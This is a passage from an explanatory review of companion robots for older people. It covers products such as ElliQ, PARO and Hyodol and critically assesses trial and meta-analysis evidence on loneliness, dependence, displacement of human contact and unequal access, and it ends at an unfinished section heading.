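# Companion Robots at Home: Dependence, Loneliness and Unequal Access to Care

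## What is a companion robot, and what harm might one do?

A companion robot is a physical device that keeps a person company through speech, touch or movement. Makers and public programmes aim these robots mostly at older people who live alone. Some users buy their own, and others get one free from a city, a state agency or a charity. Researchers often separate social robots, which provide company and emotional support, from service robots, which fetch and carry. In *Living with a robot at home*, Hung, Case and colleagues (2026) consider this distinction important because a robot's function affects how people take to it. Companion robots are social robots, though many also remind users about pills and meals.

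Interest in companion robots stems from an ageing population. There were 1.1 billion people aged 60 or over in 2023, and WHO's *Mental health of older adults* (2026) projects 2.1 billion by 2050. Several countries are already short of care staff, and governments have begun distributing robots. People disagree about whether the robots relieve loneliness or just give others a reason to stay away.

### The main types

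Pet-like robots are the simplest companion robots. PARO is a robotic baby seal, and the Joy for All range consists of cats and dogs. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building a companion* that the designers of both wanted to calm people with dementia, often in care homes. A Joy for All cat does nothing but purr, meow and move when its owner strokes it. Its sensors and motors are inside the toy, so it doesn't need a company server. It also cannot talk. When Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026), in *What Does a Meow Mean?*, wanted the cat to remind people about medicine, they had to add a small computer and a collar with a display. In their online test of 315 people over 65, 85% understood the medicine reminder from a picture of pills alone, compared with 62% when the picture came with a meow.

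Tabletop companion robots talk with their users. The best known is ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, which offers it only in the United States. It looks like a desk lamp next to a touch screen. It starts conversations itself, using a camera and microphone to detect that someone is near and software to pick the moment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, describes how Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in New York State, uses the one he has had for about four years. In the morning the robot greets him, asks how he slept and gives the weather. Later he may play games, look at pictures of the Grand Canyon, or join online bingo with hundreds of other older people. Sometimes he tells it to leave him alone for a while. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, puts the number of contacts at 45 a day in Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), *Negotiating independence*. Broadbent,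 Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, report that the unprompted approaches surprised or annoyed some users.

BOCCO emo, a small Japanese robot, looks similar but can work very differently. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) tested a version in and around Tokyo in which the user spoke a message, a trained staff member elsewhere wrote a reply, and the robot read it aloud. Staff worked in shifts around the clock. Only the quizzes, reminders, and morning and evening greetings were automated, and relatives could send messages through the robot from their phones. Users averaged 5.5 exchanges a day. Much of the company this operator-mediated robot provides comes from people, so findings about it may not apply to talking robots in general.

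Hyodol is a doll in the form of a grandchild, made by a South Korean startup of the same name. Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) describes a 78-year-old woman, Bang Chun-ja, whose doll greets her when she comes home, sings when she is bored, and reminds her about meals and medicine. She says she prefers it to people. The doll also monitors its user. According to Aju Daily, it alerts a control centre after 24 hours without movement nearby, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone* describes a built-in module that sends daily data to the user's children and social workers. This monitoring has an obvious appeal in South Korea, where more than 3,920 people died alone in 2024 and lay undiscovered for some time. The company says about 14,500 of the dolls are in use, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea,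 AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026).

Mobile and humanoid machines are rarer in homes. Amazon's Astro drives from room to room and can follow its owner. Pepper, a humanoid, has mostly been used in institutions. Hung and colleagues describe a trial in England and Japan in which care-home residents used it for conversation, music, video games and contact with family. Two Cardiff University researchers note in Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) that most humanoids run for between 90 minutes and five hours on a charge, and that the systems now on trial with older people cannot lift someone after a fall, wash them or dress them. The parts of care that robots can take on today are therefore conversation, prompting and keeping watch.

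### What runs where, and what language models changed

A talking robot relies partly on computers outside the home. Intuition Robotics says that ElliQ, when idle, listens for its name and records nothing. Once a conversation starts, information begins to leave the house. Under the *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may collect health details and the content of conversations, processes and stores personal information in the cloud, and keeps it for at least six years after a person stops using the service. ElliQ therefore does not work without Wi-Fi and a paid subscription, which makes its owner dependent on the company in a way that the owner of a battery-powered toy cat is not. Amazon's Astro similarly processes navigation sensor readings on the robot but sends its map of the home to the cloud.

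After 2023, makers began to change how the robots talk by adding large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which composes new replies instead of choosing from replies written in advance. Earlier ElliQs could already start conversations and refer back to old ones, but they relied on pre-programmed routines. ElliQ's maker added a language model with ElliQ 3, released in January 2024, as *Intuition Robotics Releases ElliQ 3 Robot With Upgraded Hardware* (2024) describes, and now combines several models. Hyodol had moved to ChatGPT by the time Semafor published *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025).

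A user can talk about nearly anything, but nobody at Intuition Robotics sees a reply before the user hears it. The company therefore puts three filters around the models: the safety controls that the models' developers supply, its own model that intercepts medical advice and signs of a mental health crisis, and a final set of fixed rules. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* summarises interviews in which 17 older people in London and 8 patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka saw promise in a language-model robot but raised concerns about delays, clumsy turn-taking and shallow talk.

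Berlinger and colleagues, two of whom work for Intuition Robotics, say that no long-term data yet exist on how older people use AI tools. Findings about a purring robot cat, or about a robot backed by human staff, may not apply to a machine that chats freely all day. Such a machine could plausibly relieve loneliness more, but also make people rely on it more.

### Loneliness and social isolation

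WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the relationships a person wants and those they have. Social isolation is an objective lack of contact with other people. The two often occur together, but not always.

Two invented people show the difference between loneliness and isolation. Irene, 81, is lonely but not isolated. She lives with her daughter's family and sees four people at breakfast every day, but her husband died last year, nobody in the house knew her friends, and she feels that no one really talks to her. Walter, 78, is isolated but not lonely. He lives alone outside a village, speaks to a neighbour about once a week and likes it that way. A talking robot might ease Irene's loneliness without changing how many people she sees. It might leave Walter's feelings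 unchanged but make it easier for the neighbour to skip a week, which a study that measured only loneliness would miss.

WHO estimates that about one person in six worldwide was lonely between 2014 and 2023. The rate was about 24% in low-income countries and 11% in high-income ones, yet companion robots have spread mainly in rich countries. Among older people, WHO's *Reducing social isolation and loneliness among older people* reports that 11.8% are lonely and one in four are isolated, while the plain-language summary of its 2025 commission report, *From loneliness to social connection*, says that up to one in three are isolated. *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection* cites a much higher figure for loneliness, a pooled estimate of 26% of older adults across six continents. These large differences probably arise in part because researchers asked different questions and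 used different cutoffs.

WHO links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year, based on studies that follow people over time and compare death rates. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) pooled 86 such studies of older adults and found a death rate 14% higher among the lonely and 35% higher among the socially isolated. The loneliness result varied a lot from study to study, and the paper's checks suggested that studies finding no link had tended to go unpublished.

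It is also hard to tell whether the loneliness or the illness came first. In *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States*, 11.3% of adults with a recorded diagnosis of loneliness died within five years, against 9.7% of similar adults without one. The gap was already 1.4 percentage points after one year and had grown only to 1.6 after five, which is roughly what one would expect if some of the lonely patients were already seriously ill. A robot that makes someone less lonely may be worth having for that reason alone, but we shouldn't assume it will lengthen their life.

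### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 items about how a person feels about their relationships, each with four possible answers from "never" to "always". Scores run from 20 to 80, and higher scores mean greater loneliness. Moving three answers by one step each, such as from "sometimes" to "rarely", changes the score by 3 points. A three-item version, scored from 3 to 12, allows quick screening.

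A control group is the participants who do not get the robot, or who get something else. It matters because people tend to join loneliness studies when they feel especially lonely, and many would feel somewhat better a month later even without a robot. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the BOCCO emo trial, loneliness fell by 3.7 points among people with the robot and by 0.6 among people without it, so the robot's estimated effect is the difference, 3.1 points, rather than the full 3.7.

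An effect size expresses a difference in standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing by it lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires:

d = (difference between the groups) ÷ (standard deviation)

Murayama and Takase assumed a standard deviation of 10 points when planning their trial, so a 3.1-point difference is an effect size (d) of about 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with the robot would be less lonely than about 62% of the people without one, compared with 50% if the robot had no effect.

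### The feared harms

Critics of companion robots tend to treat several worries as one, but each is a separate causal claim that could be true while the others are false.

The most common worry is displacement, meaning that people spend less time with the user because the robot is there. The user might chat to the robot instead of phoning a friend. A son might visit less because the robot's updates reassure him, or a social service might cut its rounds because the data arrive anyway. Care workers seem to fear this more than the people they look after do. Hung and colleagues describe a study of two home robots in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands in which the older users had few ethical concerns, while professional carers worried about a loss of human contact. Intuition Robotics has a written policy of limiting how often ElliQ approaches its user each day and of encouraging contact with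 other people, though its chief executive's pride in 45 contacts a day with the robot seems slightly at odds with this. Finding out whether displacement happens requires counting visits, calls and hours of care, which a loneliness questionnaire does not do.

Attachment, an emotional bond with the robot, may be harmless. Emotional dependence means relying on the robot for comfort so much that its absence causes distress or other relationships suffer. Functional dependence means losing the ability or habit of doing something, such as keeping track of one's own pills, because the robot does it or prompts it. In *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026) found strong attachment among Hyodol users who live alone, with both good and bad effects. Skuler says that ElliQ's users come to see it as something between a therapist and a spouse,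 which he means as praise but a critic could take as a warning.

Harm might also come when a robot is taken away because a study ends, a subscription lapses or a programme runs out of money. The loss might hurt someone whose attachment had been harmless until then, and someone who relied on the robot's medication reminders might start missing doses.

The remaining two fears concern money. One is that only better-off people will get a robot. ElliQ costs at least $40 a month plus a joining fee, needs home internet and speaks only English. The other is that poorer people will get a robot in place of a carer, creating two-tier care in which only those who can pay get human help. There are grounds for this fear too. Many American families cannot afford home carers, and *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* describes how South Korea has subsidised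 care technology because of staff shortages and how robots have gone to low-resource communities.

Giving robots away would address one of these fears about money, that poor people will go without them, but it could make the other come true, that poor people will get robots instead of carers. Suppose a city gives 500 robots to pensioners on low incomes. It has narrowed the gap in who owns a robot. Whether it has also created two-tier care depends on what happens to those pensioners' home visits afterwards, which a count of robots won't show.

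Defenders of companion robots counter that the robots add company where there was none. Intuition Robotics describes ElliQ as a supplement for the times when relatives and carers cannot be there, and accepts that it cannot replace human company. In Britain, a social enterprise working with Age UK South Gloucestershire, a charity for older people, offers AI characters on a screen, rather than a robot, to supplement a waiting list for human befrienders. If a person would otherwise be alone, the machine does not take the place of human company.

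That is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and it can stop being true. If the charity's funders see the characters in use and decide that the befrienders are no longer urgent, the characters become a replacement for befrienders instead of an addition. The claim also doesn't resolve the worries about dependence and withdrawal, because someone with no other company has the most to gain from a robot and probably takes its removal hardest.

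## Do companion robots make people less lonely?

Companion robots probably make some people a little less lonely, at least for a few weeks. There are many studies, but the evidence is limited because most of them took place in institutions or had no control group, and hardly any used the kind of talking robot that companies sell today. The most useful trial of how a robot affects someone living alone comes from Tokyo.

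### The Tokyo trial

Murayama and Takase ran their trial of BOCCO emo, a small robot that reads out replies written by staff, between February 2023 and June 2024. Their flyers invited older people to chat with a robot every day and did not present it as a treatment for loneliness. Participants had to be at least 65, live alone, have no cognitive or physical impairment, and score at least 6 on the three-item loneliness scale. Of the 76 people screened, 73 qualified. A computer assigned 36 to have the robot for four weeks and 37 to go without until the trial was over. Five people dropped out, leaving 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and all but four were women.

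Both groups started at about 40 on the full UCLA scale. The robot's estimated effect was 3.1 points, about 5% of the scale's range. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.4 to 5.9 points. The robot very likely reduced loneliness, but the effect could be barely noticeable or nearly twice the estimate. Psychological well-being also improved, by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale. Depression, self-rated health and how often people laughed showed no clear change.

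Murayama and Takase chose their sample size by assuming a difference of 7.0 points, which an earlier trial of PARO, the robotic seal, had found and which they considered meaningful. Even the upper end of their interval is below that. To explain the smaller difference, they suggest that Japanese people may play down loneliness, and that people at home lead more varied lives than care-home residents do. A simpler explanation is that the PARO trial had only 20 people in each group, and small trials that get published tend to overstate effects.

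The trial also cannot show whether the improvement came from the robot itself or from the people communicating through it. Participants with robots got replies from staff, reminders and messages from relatives, while the controls received no service. If the controls had had a phone line to the same staff and their loneliness had also fallen by 3 points more than expected, contact with staff would explain the improvement. If it had not, something about having a talking object in the room would matter. The participants' comments lend some support to both explanations. An 84-year-old woman felt calm just having the robot around. A 90-year-old woman said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical but that this was like talking to a person, and staff were in fact sending replies.

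Murayama and Takase think their result probably carries over to fully automated robots, because their participants described much the same experiences as users of automated robots in other studies. That conclusion seems hasty, since two services can both feel comforting and still differ a lot in how much they help. Murayama and Takase also report that participants found the conversations authentic precisely because people, not software, had written the replies.

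Expectations may also have contributed, because participants knew whether they had a robot. Staff of SECOM, one of the two companies behind the service, handed out the loneliness questionnaires when they installed the robot and when they collected it. People filled in the forms themselves, and the researchers asked them to answer honestly, but someone who has just had a month's free use of a robot may not want to report that it made no difference. The data analysts, however, did not know who was in which group.

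### Did the people with least contact gain most?

A city with fewer robots than lonely pensioners would want to know who benefits most. Murayama and Takase (2026) used the Tokyo data to study this question in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*. The controls had received the robot for four weeks after the trial, so the researchers could pool 34 people who had it first with 33 who had it later. Loneliness fell by 2.6 points on average while the robot was in the home, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 13.

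They then sorted people by how often they saw or spoke to relatives, friends and neighbours: at least four times a week, one to three times a week, or less than once a week. Loneliness scores fell by about 2.1 points more with each step towards less contact. People who had been lonelier than the median at the start also improved more, by about 2.5 points.

This result isn't enough reason to send robots to the most isolated people. Everyone in the analysis had a robot while the researchers measured the change, so the improvement may have had other causes. For example, a woman might fill in the first questionnaire while her sister, her only regular visitor, is in hospital. If the sister is visiting again a month later, the woman would feel less lonely even without the robot. Losing or regaining one person can make a large difference to people with little contact, and regression to the mean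 will produce some improvement among very lonely people anyway. Murayama and Takase acknowledge this and call their findings a source of hypotheses. A fairer test would compare low-contact people with and without a robot during the randomised month, though with 68 participants it would have had little chance of detecting an effect.

Some of the numbers are also puzzling. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that people who got the robot immediately improved by 3.2 points *less* than those who waited. The raw figures show the opposite: loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the immediate group and 2.6 points overall, which implies a fall of only about 1.5 in the group that waited. The researchers find the adjusted result difficult to explain and suggest differences between the two periods. A mistake in coding the groups also seems possible. The confidence intervals for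 contact and for initial loneliness are lopsided around their estimates, and symmetrical ones would just cross zero, so the finding about people with least contact is borderline even as a correlation.

### The nursing-home trials

The hope that robots relieve loneliness came largely from studies in nursing homes. In 2008 Banks, Willoughby and Banks tested AIBO, Sony's robot dog, with American residents and found that it reduced loneliness compared with usual care. Visits from a living dog had a similar effect. In 2013 Robinson and colleagues published the New Zealand trial of PARO from which the Tokyo researchers later took their 7-point target. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* pooled the two trials and found an effect size of −0.51, with negative values meaning less loneliness. The interval ran from −1.24 to 0.22, so the two small trials could not rule out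 an average effect of zero. In 2022 Papadopoulos and colleagues tried Pepper, a humanoid robot, with care-home residents for two weeks and found no significant change.

### What the 2025 meta-analysis contains

In the meta-analysis *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) pooled 19 studies of 1,083 older people, giving more weight to the more precise studies. They found an average effect of d = −0.59, about twice the size of the Tokyo result. They describe the effect as large and the evidence as robust, but their tables give reason to doubt both descriptions, at least for people living at home.

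Eleven of the 19 studies had no control group and simply measured loneliness before and after people got a robot. These are the eight that did have one:

| Robot | Setting | People with / without the robot | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO, a robot dog | Nursing home, United States | 13 / 13 | 8 |
| PARO | Nursing home, New Zealand | 20 / 20 | 12 |
| Temi, a mobile talking robot | Nursing homes, Germany | 30 / 20 | 6 |
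| PARO | Nursing home, China | 26 / 26 | 8 |
| Robotic cat | Hospital, Turkey | 18 / 18 | Not stated |
| Pepper | Nursing homes, more than one country | 12 / 11 | 2 |
| PARO | Dementia care centre, Taiwan | 58 / 60 | 6 |
| PIO | Own homes, South Korea | 32 / 33 | 6 |

Only one study in the meta-analysis, of a robot called PIO, took place in people's own homes. PIO is apparently the parrot-shaped robot that *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* describes as hatching from an egg and growing into an adult bird. In this controlled study of 65 people, those who had the robot ended up significantly less lonely than the controls. The result is encouraging, but it is the meta-analysis's only evidence on whether robots help older people at home.

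Some of the companions studied were not physical robots. Two of the 19 studies used Amazon Alexa, a voice assistant usually built into a loudspeaker, and another used a virtual agent called Karen alongside a physical robot. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between pet robots and voice assistants. They take this to mean that sophistication matters little and that the important thing is the meaning people give to the interaction. But the studies may also be too few and too different for such a comparison. The interval for the difference runs from about −1.0 to 1.0, so voice assistants could be far better than pet robots or far worse.

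The home studies without controls include two American samples, of 168 and 125 people, who received an animatronic pet and make up more than a quarter of everyone in the meta-analysis. Both samples appear to come from a programme that *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes as a collaboration between AARP (an American organisation for older people), the insurer UnitedHealth Group and Joy for All, which makes the pets. The programme recruited insurance customers who had already reported being lonely. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* reports that loneliness fell significantly after one month with a pet and was still lower after two. But some of that drop could be regression to the mean, and nobody tracked similar customers who received no pet.

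### Larger effects in institutions

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found that robots reduced loneliness more in institutions than in people's own homes, by about 0.4 standard deviations in nursing homes and 0.5 in dementia care centres. They argue that residents of institutions are cut off from wider society and have few chances to socialise, so a robot helps them more. Murayama and Takase give nearly the opposite explanation for the same pattern, suggesting that residents' frequent contact with other people may amplify the robot's effect. Neither team tested its explanation.

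Another possibility is that residents of institutions benefit from the company that comes with the robot. In the Taiwanese PARO trial, for instance, residents spent time with the robot seal in weekly half-hour group sessions for six weeks. Those who felt less lonely afterwards may have enjoyed the seal, the group, or just having something scheduled. Someone who lives alone with a robot doesn't get the group or the scheduled sessions.

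The effect was largest in hospitals, almost 1.9 standard deviations larger than at home, but that result comes entirely from the Turkish study of a robotic cat, with 18 patients in each group. The finding that robots work better in Turkey than in the United States comes from the same study, and Mehrabi and Ghezelbash connect it with Turkey's communal habits of caring. They also found a larger effect in Japan, which they connect with Japanese familiarity with robots, but the evidence is a single study of six nursing-home residents with AIBO and no control group. It is quite possible that culture affects how people respond to robots, but we can learn almost nothing about this from these comparisons.

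The controlled studies showed a larger average effect (−0.88) than the uncontrolled ones (−0.40), but this is not reassuring either. A control group normally makes an effect look smaller. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that rigorous methods capture the true effect better, but seven of the eight controlled studies come from institutions, where the effects were larger, and one of them is the Turkish study.

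The printed confidence interval for the controlled studies also contains an error. It runs from −1.71 to 0.042, which includes zero, but this is inconsistent with the p-value of 0.042, which is significant at the usual 5% threshold. An interval of this kind should extend equally far on each side of the estimate. The lower end is about 0.83 below the estimate of −0.878, so the upper end should be about −0.04, and a minus sign is almost certainly missing. With the minus sign restored, the result is just significant, and the average effect in controlled studies could be anything from negligible to very large.

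### The missing studies

Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the published ones overstate the true effect. To check for it, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash plotted each study's effect against its precision. Small studies are imprecise, so without this bias their results should scatter widely but evenly around the average. Instead, they skewed towards large reductions in loneliness.

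They also ran Egger's test, a regression meant to detect this kind of asymmetry, and reported a significant intercept as a sign of bias. But as they describe the calculation, the intercept would differ from zero whenever robots work, even if no studies are missing, so the lopsided plot is better evidence of bias.

They reply that the plot may be lopsided for an innocent reason. Robots are meant to reduce loneliness, so a study is unlikely to show a large increase. This assumes part of what the studies are supposed to find out. A robot could plausibly leave some people lonelier, perhaps by disappointing them or reminding them of the company they lack.

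Even if robots never harmed anyone, some small studies would find bad results by chance. Suppose a robot reduces loneliness, with a true effect of d = −0.3, and many teams each compare 13 people who use it with 13 controls. More than one team in five would find that the robot group ended up lonelier than the controls, and others would find a trivial difference. Researchers struggle to publish such results or never write them up, and if they are missing, the average of the remaining results overstates the benefit.

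Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's own estimates are also hard to reconcile with their reply. They found that true effects varied between the controlled studies with a standard deviation of about 1, which is larger than the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, a robot would make people lonelier in about one setting in five. The real share is probably lower, because a few extreme results have probably inflated the estimated variation. But the data do not show that increases in loneliness are too unlikely to consider. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also list among their limitations that the pooled figure may overstate the real effect.

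### What other reviews found

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised controlled trials of systems that use AI. Three of these measured loneliness: the Pepper trial, the Taiwanese PARO trial and an American trial of a voice assistant. The average effect was −0.67, a little larger than Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's, but the interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23. Because there were only three trials and their results conflicted, the average is not very informative. Gou and colleagues rate the certainty as low and conclude that current evidence does not support an effect on loneliness. They found a small reduction in depression across seven trials.

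Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026) took a more permissive approach in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, which covered robots, voice assistants and chatbots that hold conversations on their own, used by older people without cognitive impairment. They had hoped to compare people with and without the technology, but too few studies allowed it, so they pooled changes from before to after use. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and by 0.48 in the four robot studies (interval 0.02 to 0.94).

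None of the studies in Satake and colleagues' review found that loneliness got worse, and tests for publication bias were negative, which both count in the robots' favour. However, before-and-after changes also reflect regression to the mean, enjoyment of something new and participants' wish to please the researcher. Satake and colleagues note that no study used blinded assessment of outcomes, and that none measured social isolation with a validated scale. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, so nearly all the data in these averages come from robots that could not hold an open-ended conversation.

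The evidence for care robots in general looks no stronger. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials in children and adults. They pooled results for seven outcomes, including depression and quality of life, but not for loneliness. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as the agitation and mood changes that accompany dementia, improved significantly, and that result disappeared in five of six checks that each left out one trial. They conclude that the evidence does not yet justify routine use.

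### Newer studies in people's homes

Since 2025 more researchers have put robots into people's homes. The study most similar to the Tokyo trial is South Korean, *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (*Journal of Applied Gerontology*, 2026). For two months it followed 60 older people who lived alone, 30 with an AI care robot and 30 without. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, loneliness, social isolation and depression all changed significantly more favourably in the robot group. In interviews, users spoke of companionship and of getting their daily routine back.

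This result is encouraging because the study found an effect on loneliness at home, against a control group, over a period twice as long as the Tokyo trial. The scoping review gives neither the size of the effect nor the method of allocation. If participants got a robot because they wanted one, they may have differed from the controls from the start, for instance by being more willing to try new things.

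A pilot trial of robotic pets in Pittsburgh measured positive and negative emotions but not loneliness. It enrolled 50 older people, 24 of them with dementia, along with their caregivers, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025). Half chose a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy at the start, and the rest got one after four weeks. Positive emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 with a pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 without one. Negative emotions declined slightly in both groups, with no difference between them.

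The opening question in the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Companion Robotic Pets and Older Adults*, is whether such a pet reduces loneliness, but the hypotheses concern engagement, mood and the caregivers' own experience. Caregivers also supplied all the mood scores, and they could see whether the patient had a robot cat. A caregiver who likes the cat may well report that the patient is happier. The researchers suggest comparing the robot with an ordinary stuffed animal next time. That would help to show whether the purring and barking matter, or whether any new soft object that people can talk about would have the same effect.

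Several studies without a control group found little change in loneliness. Hyodol, the South Korean grandchild doll, is in far more homes than most robots in these trials. Researchers sorted its users into three types by how they engaged with the doll. Loneliness and depression scores were lower afterwards in some of these groups, but the scoping review reports that the changes were not statistically significant. A small study can miss a real effect, so this does not show that the doll fails. Still, the doll has been distributed more widely than the evidence supports.

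In *A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone*, Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2025) installed RoBoHoN, a 20-centimetre humanoid that follows scripted conversations, in the homes of 11 people in Osaka for 16 weeks. The nine who finished found the robot easy to use and said it gave them more chances to speak. Their loneliness fell by a median of 2 points on the UCLA scale, which could easily be chance with nine people. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 who kept RoBoHoN at home for a year and a half. The women enjoyed talking to it and four wanted to keep using it, but their scores on standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement.

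People can evidently like a robot a good deal without becoming measurably less lonely. The questionnaires may miss some benefit, since a few pleasant minutes a day may be worth having even if they don't change how someone feels about their relationships in general. One would also expect this result if a robot is fun to have around but does not supply what lonely people are missing.

In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling gave Pleo, a robot dinosaur, to 29 older people, some in their own homes and some in nursing homes. Most participants used Pleo slightly less as the days went by, and changes in use were unrelated to how lonely they were. By the end, some aspects of acceptance had fallen, particularly among people with little social support, who are supposed to benefit most. Baisch and Kolling suggest that interacting with a machine may make people more aware of their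 loneliness. They did not test this, and two weeks without a control group could not have settled it. But the idea is reasonable, and it conflicts with the assumption that robots are unlikely to make anyone lonelier.

The Tokyo and Pleo findings also differ on who benefits. In Tokyo, people with the least contact improved most while they had the robot, but in the Pleo study people with the least support became less fond of it. BOCCO emo's replies came from staff who could respond to what a person had just told them, whereas Pleo is a toy dinosaur that can't hold a conversation. If that explains the difference, isolated people need someone who answers, and it is not yet known whether a language model would be enough.

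There is little evidence on that so far. The scoping review describes a project in which researchers equipped a companion robot with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and improved it using feedback from focus groups. The robot answered faster and people found the conversation more natural, but their ratings of companionship changed little. In a small pilot study in Singapore, by contrast, 15 single older people became less lonely over repeated sessions with LOVOT, a robot that people mostly cuddle. The pilot had no control group, so it shows at most that other features besides better conversation are worth testing.

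### New York's "95% reduction in loneliness"

In August 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and Intuition Robotics, the maker of the tabletop robot ElliQ, announced a far more dramatic result from a pilot that had given the robot to more than 800 people. According to their *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023), users interacted with ElliQ over 30 times a day, six days a week, and the robot had "achieved a 95% reduction in loneliness".

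This most likely means that 95% of survey respondents said they felt less lonely with ElliQ, not that their loneliness fell by 95%. The Tokyo participants with a robot started at 41 on a scale whose lowest score is 20. A 95% reduction toward that minimum would have taken them to 21, meaning they gave the least lonely answer to 19 of the 20 questions. No trial of any robot has come close to that.

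The announcement cites "data reports" from the pilot but does not name a loneliness scale, give scores from before the robots arrived, or state how many people answered. If 100 of the 800 users replied and 95 of them felt less lonely, the 95% would be accurate for those who replied, but only 12% of all users would have reported feeling less lonely. The other 700 might have felt the same, or they might have stopped using the robot. People who like a device are more likely to answer questions about it, so without the response rate, nobody outside the programme can tell how well the 95% represents all users.

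The survey also had no comparison group. Some users would have become less lonely without the robot as New York emerged from the pandemic that year, and asking them whether the robot helped encourages them to credit it.

Independent academics co-authored a later survey of ElliQ users, which used CoBot-I-7, a new questionnaire about living with a companion robot. One of them, the health psychologist Elizabeth Broadbent, said in an interview for *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) that Intuition Robotics itself had mainly run the study, together with 15 government organisations, and that over 200 people had enrolled. A large majority of respondents said that ElliQ reduced their loneliness, was a good companion and improved their quality of life.

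That is decent evidence that many people who have ElliQ and answer surveys like it and believe it helps them. It also comes from months of use in real homes, which is more than most trials can offer. But to say whether a robot has made them less lonely, people have to remember how lonely they used to be and guess how they would feel now without it, and most people cannot do this reliably. The Tokyo researchers avoided the problem by asking about loneliness before and after, with questions that didn't mention the robot, and by asking the same questions of people who had no robot.

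Demaitre writes that the CoBot-I-7 study had "randomized controls". This is probably a misunderstanding, because later in the same article Broadbent calls the existing kind of study observational and says the next step for ElliQ would be a randomised controlled trial, with half the participants getting ElliQ and half something else. The article gives no response rate.

Surveys of current users also tend to miss people who have given their robot back. In *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People*, Kang, Kim and Pelish interviewed nine people who had received ElliQ free from a local office for the aging. They note that nobody had systematically evaluated the programme's benefits. Users generally found that the robot helped with loneliness but not with physical health. Seven had kept it, and two had returned it, partly because they worried about privacy.

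## Do companion robots replace human company, and would that matter?

Nobody knows how often companion robots replace human company, because researchers have rarely counted the visits, calls and conversations people have before and after a robot arrives. In care homes, robots often get residents talking to each other, at least when staff gather people around one. For people living alone, researchers have little evidence beyond what these people and their families expect to happen. Philosophers also disagree about whether losing human company would be bad for someone who felt just as happy with a robot, and data on visits could not resolve that disagreement.

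### How contact could fall or rise

A robot could displace human company by making its user less likely to seek it out. Someone who has had a pleasant chat with the robot at home may not bother going to a lunch club.

A companion robot could also change what relatives do. Suppose Rosa, 83, gets a call from her son every evening. He asks whether she has eaten and taken her pills, and then they talk about the neighbours for ten minutes. Her new robot starts sending him a message each evening to confirm the meal and the pills, so he now rings only on Sundays, for half an hour. Rosa has lost 40 minutes of conversation a week, although nobody decided she should have less company. A city that phones pensioners to check on them could also call less often if it received such messages.

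A robot can displace human company even if it isn't good company itself. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, worry about robot vacuum cleaners because an isolated person may look forward to chatting with a human cleaner. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, make a similar point about machines that feed people. A mechanical spoon is convenient, but it removes an occasion for somebody to sit with a frail person and pay attention to them.

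A robot could also increase contact. It gives people something to talk about, and it can carry messages from relatives, as BOCCO emo does in Japan. It can suggest phoning a friend, or bring people together for online bingo, as ElliQ does. The Cardiff researchers writing for Robohub think technology is more useful when it helps people keep up their relationships than when it offers them an artificial friend. In the South Gloucestershire scheme they describe, volunteer befrienders teach older people to use the app, so the older people also get some human company.

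The same feature could reduce or increase human contact. A message saying that Rosa won at trivia might reassure her son that he needn't call, or give him a reason to call and congratulate her.

### What researchers have seen in care homes

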